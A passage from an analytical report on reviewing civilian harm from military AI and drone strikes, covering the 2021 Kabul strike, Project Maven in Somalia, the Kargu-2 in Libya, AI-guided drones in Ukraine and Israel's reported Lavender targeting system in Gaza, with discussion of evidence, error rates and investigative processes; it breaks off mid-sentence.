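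Central Command finished its investigation at about the same time, a week and a half after the strike, without resolving what caused the fireball. On 17 September McKenzie admitted that the strike was a "tragic mistake" and that the dead probably had no connection with ISIS-K. He said his investigators had used "some of the stuff The New York Times did" as well as their own sources.

The military might have reached the same conclusion without the newspaper, since it already knew about the children. But it could not learn who Ahmadi was by counting children on video. The reporters added evidence that aerial footage could not provide, from people who knew why he had made each stop.

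### Why Said found no violation of law

Said, who was outside the chain of command that ordered the strike, conducted a second investigation. The Defense Department's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary, records that he interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. He found that they genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat, and that execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication led to the deaths. He found no violation of law, including the law of war. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that he also found no criminal negligence by any individual and described an "aggregate process breakdown".

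Said judged the strike team on the information available to it at the time. The team knew of many threats, had just seen a devastating attack and thought the courtyard contained no civilians. It set the missile to explode inside the car to limit the damage. If the team's mistakes were honest and reasonable, the strike could be lawful even though everyone it killed was a civilian.

It is harder to say whether they were reasonable. Said confirmed that a child was visible on video two minutes before the launch, but thought that a viewer would have had to be looking for children to notice. He later told the Times that two children were visible nine seconds before the launch. Just Security calls Said's view a generous reading of a serious error, because after 20 years of drone strikes the team should have had someone whose job was to look for children. The CIA also had a drone overhead, and its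 analysts reportedly saw children but could not warn the strike team in time.

The defence of the strike also relied on two different descriptions of the time available. McKenzie stressed that it was "not a rushed strike", since the team had watched the car for eight hours. Later in the same briefing he said his forces had lacked the time to study the target's normal pattern of life. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said also emphasised the time pressure, contrasting the weeks he had spent on the data with the strike team's few hours. Eight hours was probably too short to learn Ahmadi's routine, but it was long enough to have someone argue that he was innocent or to look up the office he had entered.

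Said recommended new procedures to reduce confirmation bias, share information and check for civilians. If those steps were feasible in August 2021, the military arguably failed to take feasible precautions, even if no individual was criminally negligent. He may have addressed this in his full report, but it is classified. The summary gives his legal conclusion but not the reasoning an outside lawyer would need to test it.

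### Why the military changed only one of the findings

Journalists could reach Kabul more easily than rural Syria, but that only partly explains the difference between the two cases. Photographers were at the wrecked van the day after the Barisha raid, and NPR interviewed residents, medical staff and relatives. US investigators do not appear to have visited Barisha, and in Kabul the United States had no troops outside the airport and soon had none in Afghanistan.

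Ahmadi had an American employer, colleagues who had been in the car that day, and cameras that had recorded him at work. Seven of the dead in Kabul were children, whom nobody could plausibly call fighters. Barakat, by contrast, was the only survivor among three adult men, and the military could dismiss him as an enemy with a motive to lie. The Zomia Center, a group that supports civilian victims, later found receipts showing that he had been transporting olives to a press in the days before the strike. The receipts support his story, but less directly than a video of his journey would have.

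The timing of press attention was probably decisive. Reporters were citing ten civilian deaths in Kabul while the military was still conducting its first review, and the Times published its reconstruction 12 days after the strike. NPR's first report on Barisha appeared more than five weeks after the raid, which President Donald Trump had called "impeccable". If the military had accepted Barakat's claim, it would have had to qualify one of its most celebrated successes.

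The Times obtained the 66 pages on Kabul long after McKenzie had apologised, so released records do not explain that reversal. Released records mattered more for Barisha, where they let NPR compare the claim of hostile intent with the distances and times in the military's own account. NPR (2024) reported that the Pentagon had opened a new investigation after this coverage and pressure from several Democratic members of Congress. According to Shabibi, the Pentagon never released the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the second review upheld the rejection, overturned it or reached no conclusion.

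The military's claim about the Kabul strike was also easier to disprove. It had said that Ahmadi was carrying explosives and visiting a terrorist base, and reporters could check both statements. At Barisha, the military relied heavily on how the van's movement had looked to troops in the dark. Proof that the men worked at an olive press would show that the military was wrong to call them fighters, but not that the troops had been unreasonable to fear them.

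Even after the admission in Kabul, none of Ahmadi's surviving relatives had received money from the US government for the strike by January 2023. Barakat, who has five children and can no longer work, had received no admission either.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The Kabul strike team did not use Maven. Kraus cites a Maven team member who argued that the ten civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Google was an early contractor and left after its employees protested. The argument has some merit. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes using object detection to warn crews when more people enter a target area, and such an alert might have drawn attention to the children in the courtyard. It would not have identified Ahmadi as an aid worker, and an analyst convinced that he was a bomber might have fired anyway.

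In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a broader comparison from Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. The figures below come from a summary of their article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
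|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes and 19 reflect the higher toll per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence that the underlying risk changed. Only about nine of the 64 earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians, and a difference of this size would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk had stayed the same.

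American policy also changed. In 2017, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". It loosened the requirement that commanders there have near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk in each one. Because the new rules took effect before Maven arrived, the "before" figures include some strikes carried out under them.

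It is unclear how much the troops in Somalia used Maven at first. According to Kraus, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it, then later learned with a contractor's help that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. The "after" period therefore includes strikes made while Maven was disconnected. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, which is a fair reading of the figures, though they don't show that it increased harm either.

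The operators had reason to be sceptical, since early Maven was often wrong. Defense One (2017) reported that in a Middle East trial the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building in drone video about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and about 80 per cent after just over a week and several updates. In new terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models' accuracy was below 30 per cent and at times below 10, according to Manson's book. In Somalia, more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect. In later tests, made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

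These results are not directly comparable, because testers used different footage and a model can score badly either by missing real objects or by reporting objects that are not there. They also describe versions that developers have since replaced, so they are not a sound basis for estimating the accuracy of the Maven that US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

A better comparison would need a record of which strikes used AI and what it contributed, so that researchers could compare attacks made under the same rules. The military may not have such a record. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), an investigation with Airwars, examined American strikes in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Weeks later, a senior US official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets, but when Central Command was later asked about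 this, it said it "did not know".

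## Libya in 2020 and drones in Ukraine: proving whether the machine chose the target

Central Command did not know whether AI had helped to pick its targets in Iraq, but nobody doubted that people had approved the strikes. Even human approval is uncertain for attacks in western Libya in the spring of 2020. Turkish-backed forces loyal to the UN-recognised government in Tripoli were driving back Khalifa Haftar's army. UN experts later reported that the government side had used autonomous weapons, and several news outlets suggested that robots might, for the first time, have hunted people without human control.

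The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone from the Turkish company STM. It is a loitering munition, which can hover over an area before it dives into a target and explodes.

### Two sentences in a 548-page report

The claim comes from a 2021 report to the UN Security Council by its Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

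The word "or" means the first sentence would be true even if larger, remotely piloted drones had carried out every attack on the convoys. In its next paragraph, the panel wrote more firmly that both kinds of weapon had continually harassed the retreating units. But it gave no date, place or number for the Kargu-2 attacks and did not identify anyone they had killed.

Some journalists thought the panel had reported deaths. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the ICRC's casebook, reproduces an article from the technology site The Verge that said Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from drone attacks. In the panel's text, that phrase directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to them. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also noted that the panel had not said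 for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

The panel's evidence is hard to assess because one footnote covers its whole account of how the fighting changed that year. The footnote lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, but does not link any of them to the claim about autonomy. The panel also included a one-page infographic on the Kargu-2 and a table entry that describes the weapon only as a "loitering munition" and records that the panel had identified Turkey's transfer of it on 27 May 2020.

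The panel documented other attacks much more thoroughly. For a strike on a military college in January 2020, it reproduced a list of 26 dead students and a technical committee's identification of the missile from fragments. It had less reason to establish how the Kargu-2 chose its targets, because Turkey would have broken the embargo by delivering the drones whether people or software controlled them. The panel said Turkey was among the states that gave no answers, or no detailed ones, to its questions about arms trafficking. The United Nations declined to comment on the report, according to a news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

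### STM's two descriptions of one drone

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, compared what STM said about the Kargu-2 before and after the UN report. In 2018 the company advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and released a video of the drone detecting and hitting a parked pick-up truck. After the report, STM wrote that the drone was autonomous only in its navigation and that an operator carried out the strike. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button", and a spokesperson called the information in the UN report "speculative, unverified".

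Bode and Watts think that STM probably changed its wording, not the drone. That seems likely, but neither description is good evidence of what happened in Libya. Arms companies have a reason to exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down to critics. The 2018 video also advertised the ability to "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". If a person enters the coordinates, that person has chosen the place. Even if the drone had a mode for choosing its own targets, the crews in Libya may not have used it.

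STM still describes its drones as both autonomous and operator-controlled. In 2025 it called a new Kargu that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous", but reported that the drone made its test attack under an operator's control. STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026) announced the Kargu's first European sale and put the number of countries using the company's drones at 15.

Outside analysts disagreed about how to interpret the panel's words. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told The Verge that the panel "heavily implies" that the weapons used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London said that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the battle, so even a reliable count of the dead would not show which weapon had killed them.

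*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that the drones could probably pick out moving objects on video but not set priorities or carry out complex tactics. McDonald's reading is the safest. The panel may have had a confidential source who knew how the crews had configured their drones, but it did not report one.

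### Why wreckage rarely settles the question

A small attack drone can reach its target in several ways, and some models offer more than one of them.

| Mode | What a person chooses | What the software does | Can it work without a link to the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand | The target, and the course until impact | Keeps the drone stable | No, it needs a radio link or a fibre-optic cable |
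| Preset coordinates | A point on the map | Flies there and hits whatever is there | Yes |
| Automatic final guidance | A target on a video screen | Follows the target and steers into it | Yes, once the person has marked the target |
| Autonomous search | An area and a type of target | Finds something that fits and attacks it | Yes |

Only a drone in autonomous search is an autonomous weapon system, because in the other modes a person selects the target or the point of impact. But three of the four modes can work without a link, so the panel could have been right that the drones needed no connection and still wrong to call them autonomous. The panel's word "find" suggests a search, and preset coordinates would be little use against a moving convoy. But a drone following a truck that its operator had marked would also fit most of the description.

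Kallenborn said a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", because the difference is in the programming. A witness on the ground can describe the dive and the explosion but can't tell whether a person or software was steering.

Investigators can identify a drone's model from fragments, which is often enough for an embargo inspector. In April 2020, for example, someone posted a photograph from Libya of a Warmate, a Polish loitering munition. The manufacturer confirmed what it was, but Bode and Watts could not establish who had operated it. It is even harder to establish whether the drone or its operator chose the target, because the warhead usually destroys the drone's computer and memory.

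An unexploded drone is much more useful because engineers may be able to copy its software and recover a flight log, if the drone kept one they can read. UNIDIR warns that even examining a weapon's insides may not show what it can do. At best, the software can show which modes were available, so investigators would still need the log or the launch settings to learn which mode the crew used that day.

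### A target chosen by a person and an attack finished by software

Jamming has given both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to use automatic final guidance. The operator flies the drone by live video and marks a target on the screen, such as a truck. The software stores the truck's appearance, looks for the best match in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If jamming or a hill then blocks the signal, the attack continues. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (УНН, September 2026), a Ukrainian news agency report, described AI that helped drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator.

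While the link works, a drone of this kind normally sends video and flight data to a ground station, which can record them. After the link fails, it sends nothing, and any data stored on board blows up with the drone, so the last seconds are the hardest to review. Suppose the operator marks a tank, the link fails, and the software loses the tank in smoke and locks on to a farmer's tractor. The operator's recording will show a person choosing a lawful target, but not why the drone hit the farmer.

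Ukraine has described some of its own attacks without making clear whether the drones chose their targets. Коваленко (2025), in *Українські дрони з ШІ змінюють хід війни та завдають ударів*, summarised a Financial Times report on AI drones that struck Russian targets without a pilot, a phrase that could mean either final guidance or autonomous search. Ukraine's security service was more specific about its attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, saying that some drones had lost their signal, followed a planned route with the help of AI and exploded when they reached designated targets.

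If so, people had chosen those targets in advance. This is the attacker's account, and pictures of burnt-out bombers cannot confirm it. It matters little for a legal review, though, because a bomber at a military airfield is a lawful target however the drone reached it.

### The jammed drones over Kyiv

The mode matters far more in a city. On 2 December 2026 a Russian jet-powered drone hit the car park beside Kyiv's National Opera and damaged the German embassy opposite. The next day one struck the roof of a shopping centre in the residential district of Obolon, killing at least four people, and another killed one person in a block of flats. These details come from *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report that Russia was increasingly attacking Kyiv with drones that use AI to detect targets.

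Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, told reporters he thought that when Ukraine jams these drones, those with the standard program keep searching for a target while they have fuel, and those with another program strike anywhere. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that he said jamming forced the drones to select targets with their on-board systems. Stanovych's *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (2026) reports that he said jamming could not shoot them down or redirect them. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* also relies on him.

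All four articles therefore depend for much of their technical explanation on one official, whose country is under attack. But he admitted that Ukrainian jamming affects where the drones come down, which a Ukrainian official would have little reason to invent. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, a newsletter on the arms used in the war, also reported that the drones used on 2 December had autonomous guidance and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Her report makes Beskrestnov's account more plausible but does not establish what a particular drone did above the shopping centre.

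A hole in the roof has at least four possible explanations. A Russian planner may have entered the building's coordinates, the software may have mistaken it for a target, the drone may have lost its way and followed an instruction to hit anything, or Ukrainian air defences may have damaged it. If a planner chose the building, the strike would be a deliberate attack on a civilian building, unless Russia had reason to think the enemy was using it. If the software made a mistake or the drone got lost, attention would shift to the people who chose the program and sent the drone into a city they knew was jammed. The law forbids attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and it is hard to see how a drone set to strike wherever it happens to be could comply.

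Ukraine could test some of these explanations without Russian help, because it knows where the drones hit and where it was jamming. If jammed drones were striking at random, what they hit should depend mostly on what was below them. If they were searching for power stations, say, the buildings they hit by mistake should tend to look like power stations. Investigators would need many impacts to see such a pattern, and they would learn more from it about the program than about any one strike.

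### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | What it could establish | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch settings | Whether the crew entered a target, coordinates or a search area, and what the drone should do if it lost its link | The attacking unit |
| Telemetry (flight and link data) | When the link failed and whether the drone changed mode | The attacking unit; the drone's own memory, if it survives |
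| Operator's video | Whether a person marked a target, and what it looked like | The attacking unit, which may publish part of it |
| Software version | Which modes the drone had and what it could recognise | The manufacturer and the attacking unit; sometimes whoever recovers an unexploded drone |
| Jamming and radio-monitoring logs | Whether there was a working radio link just before impact | The defender, and sometimes other states listening in |

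The launch settings are probably the most valuable evidence, because a crew that expects to lose contact has to decide beforehand what the drone will do after that. The settings would also show how much the crew left to the software. Bode and Watts give the Kargu-2 a maximum range of 10 kilometres, and a circle of that radius covers about 314 square kilometres. A crew that let the drone search all of it would have left far more to the software than one that limited it to a stretch of road.

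No single piece of evidence is conclusive. A unit can publish a video of an operator marking a tank and leave out the telemetry that would show whether the drone hit it. If the defender detects a live radio link until impact, someone may have been able to intervene, but software may still have picked the target. If the defender detects no link, the drone was not flown by radio, but an operator may still have flown it by hand through a fibre-optic cable, which gives off no radio signal and is used for many drones in Ukraine. Investigators can be fairly confident if the settings, telemetry and video all agree and carry matching times. But the crew may overwrite these files before anyone asks for them, unless a rule requires the unit to keep them.

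In Libya, the government's forces, their Turkish advisers or STM would have held any such files, and none had much reason to give them to an embargo panel. A reviewer without the files could still examine the decision to launch, starting with who was likely to be in the area. If only soldiers were there, most of the attacks would probably have been lawful in any mode, since the law allows attacks on retreating troops. But it protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An operator watching the video might recognise that a man with his hands up was surrendering, but software trained only to detect people might not.

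## Gaza from 2023: reviewing a system that lists people as suspected fighters

The Israeli military maintains that people approved every target in Gaza. The dispute is about how much they relied on Lavender, a software tool that reportedly rated residents by how likely they were to be fighters. UN experts reviewing the Libya case, by contrast, could not show whether a person or a drone had picked the target.

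The war began on 7 October 2023, when gunmen led by the Palestinian group Hamas killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. By August 2026 Israel's campaign had killed more than 73,000 people, according to Gaza Health Ministry figures reported in *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, Associated Press, 2026).

### What six officers described

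+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to find targets. By their account, Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its developers trained it on data about known members, and it looked for similar characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics such a system could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

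Someone had to choose the score above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer, B., told the reporters that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short. He also said that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system's results included police officers and civil defence workers, who do rescue and emergency work.

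The sources said that about two weeks into the war, the army let officers act on Lavender's output without examining the intelligence behind it. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man came home, and the air force then bombed the house, usually at night.

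The officers' dates do not fully match. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the others say the sweeping approval began. They may have worked in different units or meant different things by "mass". A reviewer would need the dated orders to work out how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

### The military's denial

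The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that an analyst must examine each potential target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and a commander decides whether to strike.

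Much of this describes the rules, whereas the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. If the military kept access logs, they could resolve much of the dispute by showing which files an analyst opened before approving a name and for how long.

The IDF's denial that it had any predictive tool is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, about software that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and chose a threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. The published extracts don't name Lavender, so he may have meant another tool, but the software he described did what the IDF later said none of its systems did. Human Rights Watch (2024) also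 concluded that Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with armed groups. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary on the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

### Where the 90 per cent came from

The army reportedly approved the wider use of Lavender after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas.

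The sample of 300 names was big enough that chance alone would rarely move the result by more than three or four percentage points. But the accuracy figure applies only to people above the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 people with the highest scores are fighters, and the army then lowers the threshold and adds another 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 are fighters. Accuracy falls to 75 per cent, although officers may still quote 90. An estimate that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, or 10 per cent of 37,000, is therefore unreliable, and the real number could be much higher.

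+972 Magazine does not report what evidence the checkers used to decide who was in Hamas. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were, so the checkers probably had little evidence beyond the same kinds of phone and contact data that produced the scores. In that case, the test mainly measured whether the checkers agreed with the software. A man who bought a second-hand phone from a Hamas member might get a high score because of the phone's history, and a checker opening his file would see the same history. Statisticians can correct an error rate for mistakes in the checkers' labels, but only if they know roughly how often the labels are wrong.

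A better test would use evidence that the scores were not based on. By May 2025 Israeli military intelligence had a list of 47,653 people it considered active in the two military wings. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* cites sources who said the list came from the groups' own documents. If nobody had used those documents to train Lavender, the army could check how many of the 37,000 appear in them. Captured lists may also be out of date, but their mistakes would differ from those in phone data. The army has not published such a comparison.

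Even a perfect test of the names would not have shown how often the bombs killed the right man. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. The man might also have gone out again before the attack. In the full Lavender article, reposted on the website Transcend, one officer described a man whom the army believed to be at home at 8 pm. He had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 am. Two other families with children were in the building.

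To see how such errors add up, suppose that 90 per cent of the names are right, that 85 per cent of those men still have their phones, and that 90 per cent of those are still at home when the bomb falls:

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.69

Only 69 strikes in 100 would then hit a correctly identified man. The second and third figures are invented, but the officers described both kinds of failure. Checking for a male voice would reveal that a man's phone had passed to his wife, but not that it had passed to his brother.

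The army would normally discover some of these errors through battle damage assessment. In earlier Gaza wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after an attack to learn who had died. The sources said the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time, so officers often did not know whether a strike had killed its intended target. If that is right, the army could not tell whether the accuracy it measured in the first weeks had lasted.

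### One list, two definitions of a fighter

The IDF's rules allow attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who take a direct part in the fighting. But Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. Police officers are normally civilians unless they also belong to the military wing or join the fighting, and someone who left the military wing years ago is normally a civilian again. The ICRC uses a narrower definition, counting people as members of an armed group only if their continuing role is to fight.

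The sample reportedly tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, a description that could cover nearly all of these cases. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they used "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Internal Security Ministry in the training data. He objected that this would make the software more likely to pick out people who communicate like civilians.

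This invented list of 100 marked people shows how much the definition matters.

| Who they are | Number | Affiliated with Hamas, past or present? | Current member of the military wing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current members of the military wing | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Police and civil defence workers | 12 | Yes | No |
| Former members | 8 | Yes | No |
| People with a member's old phone or the same name | 10 | No | No |
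| **Error rate** | | **10%** | **30%** |

The software and the list are the same in both columns. If the developers had trained Lavender on the broad definition and the checkers had also used it, they would have reported 90 per cent accuracy in good faith. But it is the narrower definition that comes closer to the legal one, and by that standard three people in ten were on the list by mistake. (A few of them might still have been lawful targets because they were taking part in the fighting, but the list would not show which.)

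The same ambiguity affects reviews of attacks with no reported connection to Lavender. In March 2025, Israeli troops at Tel al-Sultan, in southern Gaza, killed 15 people who had arrived in ambulances, a fire truck and a UN vehicle. The IDF stated in *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) that six of the dead belonged to Hamas, but did not specify whether they were in its military wing. Even if they were, the soldiers apparently did not know the victims' identities when they opened fire, so discovering them later could not make the decision to fire reasonable.

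### The other people in the house

A strike on the right man may still be unlawful because of the harm to people around him. Imagine 100 bombed houses, each containing one listed man and five civilians, with no survivors. If the list is perfect, 500 of the 600 dead are civilians, or 83 per cent. If the list is 90 per cent accurate, 510 are civilians, or 85 per cent. Making the software more accurate would hardly change the civilian share, which depends far more on how many other people the army is willing to kill with each target.

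Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior militant. According to B., the limit later fell to five for a time and then rose again. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, also found that Israel let officers endanger up to 20 people in each strike. The IDF says it weighs the military advantage and expected harm of every attack individually and never by category.

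These accounts could be consistent if commanders often refused strikes within the limit, since a limit of 20 deaths does not oblige anyone to accept 20. But the officers said that nobody weighed individual cases, so in practice any strike within the limit was allowed. A reviewer could check this by looking for strikes that commanders rejected even though the expected deaths were within the limit.

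The estimate of expected deaths may also have been too low. The officers said that software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the proportion of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five. That may be a fair average, but families usually leave together, so a particular house is more likely to hold ten people or none than five. The army was bombing houses when it believed the listed man was at home, which suggests that his family had stayed too. The estimate would then be too low for the houses the army chose to bomb, and with a limit of five, officers could have approved an attack on a house with ten people inside.

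### How an incident reaches a prosecutor

The Israeli military reviews disputed attacks through its General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism. It used the mechanism for the 2014 Gaza war, with teams of officers from outside the operation's chain of command. According to the IDF's *Investigation of allegations of misconduct*, the mechanism later became permanent on the recommendation of the Turkel Commission, an Israeli inquiry. A major general heads the mechanism. Its teams gather facts for the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, and also recommend operational changes.

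The IDF's *Addressing Alleged Misconduct in the Context of the War in Gaza* (2024) explains that most cases go to the fact-finding teams first because a civilian's death is not in itself evidence of a crime. The advocate general then decides whether the military police should open a criminal investigation and, if they do, whether to charge anyone.

The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) calls this procedure a "black box" because the findings are confidential and no policy document describes it in detail. Law scholar Shannon Bosch writes in InDaily's *Can the Israeli military be trusted to investigate itself?* (2026) that initial inquiries rely largely on soldiers' own accounts, and that investigators often fail to contact Palestinian witnesses, who may also be afraid to cooperate. Bosch adds that the advocate general advises the military during operations, and so may later have to judge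 attacks that followed that advice.

The mechanism is also badly suited to the allegations about Lavender because it examines "exceptional" incidents, while the six officers described a routine. If thousands of strikes followed the same 20-second check, none would stand out. One officer claimed that the army's international law department had given "sweeping approval" for the high civilian casualty limits. That department is part of the advocate general's corps, so a proper review would need someone from outside the corps.

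Few cases have led to convictions. After the 2014 war, the advocate general's office reviewed some 360 incidents and referred 24 for criminal investigation. By the time Lawfare described the results, three soldiers had been convicted, all for looting. In the war that began in 2023, the mechanism had completed about 150 reviews by August 2026, when the military announced decisions on five of them. The military opened criminal investigations into the Tel al-Sultan killings and into the deaths of five-year-old Hind Rajab, six of her relatives and two paramedics sent to rescue her. It closed the other three cases without a criminal investigation. The published reasons for the five decisions do not mention Lavender or any other targeting software.

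### The World Central Kitchen convoy

One of the closed cases began with an unusually fast review. On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven aid workers. Yoav Har-Even, the reserve major general who ran the fact-finding mechanism, presented his findings to the chief of staff three days later.

WVTF's *Israel's military dismisses officers over World Central Kitchen airstrike* (2024) reports that soldiers apparently mistook a bag for a rifle and that the drones' cameras could not pick up the charity's logos on the car roofs in the dark. Ynet's *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza* adds that the strike was unauthorised, the troops faced no immediate risk, and the inquiry found several violations of the rules of engagement. The military dismissed two officers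 and reprimanded three senior commanders.

The inquiry could move this quickly partly because, as in Kabul, the victims had an American employer who could say who they were. A family in a bombed house may have no such employer, and the army may have a file listing the father as a suspected fighter.

The military took another 28 months to rule out a criminal investigation. The chief military prosecutor made the decision in place of the advocate general, who knew one of the people involved. He accepted that there had been serious failures, but thought the soldiers had reasons to believe Hamas had taken over the convoy. They had seen a gunman on an aid truck, the cars had left the agreed route, and attempts to reach the charity during the half hour of tracking had failed. The charity had also hired armed guards for part of the journey without telling the IDF.

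World Central Kitchen (2026) replied that the military knew its staff were unarmed, had been told of their movements and could see the marked cars clearly. It accused the military of conflating separate events and called for an independent commission. In a joint statement published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2026), governments condemned the closure of the case "without further explanation".

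The military did publish its reasons, but they mostly explain why the soldiers thought Hamas was in the cars. They do not address the 2024 finding that the strike broke the army's own rules, and an honest mistake about the passengers cannot explain that breach. Breaking the rules of engagement is not always a crime, but the prosecutor needed to say why it wasn't one here. The video would also help outsiders judge whether the logos were visible.

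### Fifty-two announced investigations

Action on Armed Violence, a group that monitors conflicts, examined the outcomes of investigations Israel had announced. It found 52 cases in English-language media between October 2023 and June 2025, involving the deaths of 1,303 Palestinians. Firstpost reports that 39 of the cases were unresolved, seven were closed without any finding of fault, five led to disciplinary action and one ended in a conviction. The convicted man, a reservist, was sentenced to seven months in prison for abusing detainees.

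The group combined the last two figures to reach 46 cases, or 88 per cent. The Independent's *88% of Israeli war crimes investigations end without charges, watchdog says* wrongly reported that Israel had closed 88 per cent of the cases, when three-quarters of the 52 were still open. The military found no fault in seven of the 13 finished cases, or just over half. That rate may not apply to less prominent incidents, since the group counted only cases reported in the English-language press.

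The military blames delays on the difficulty of investigating properly in a combat zone. This must be true of many attacks in Gaza, but it does not explain the results in Israel's detention facilities. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Israeli military investigations into deaths in Gaza* reports 57 criminal investigations into deaths in military custody and no indictments, citing figures from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Most of those deaths happened in places with security cameras and potential witnesses.

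### What share of the dead were civilians?

In August 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published totals from the intelligence database of named fighters. By May that year it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and another 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 altogether. The Gaza Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, without separating civilians from fighters. The reporters subtracted one number from the other:

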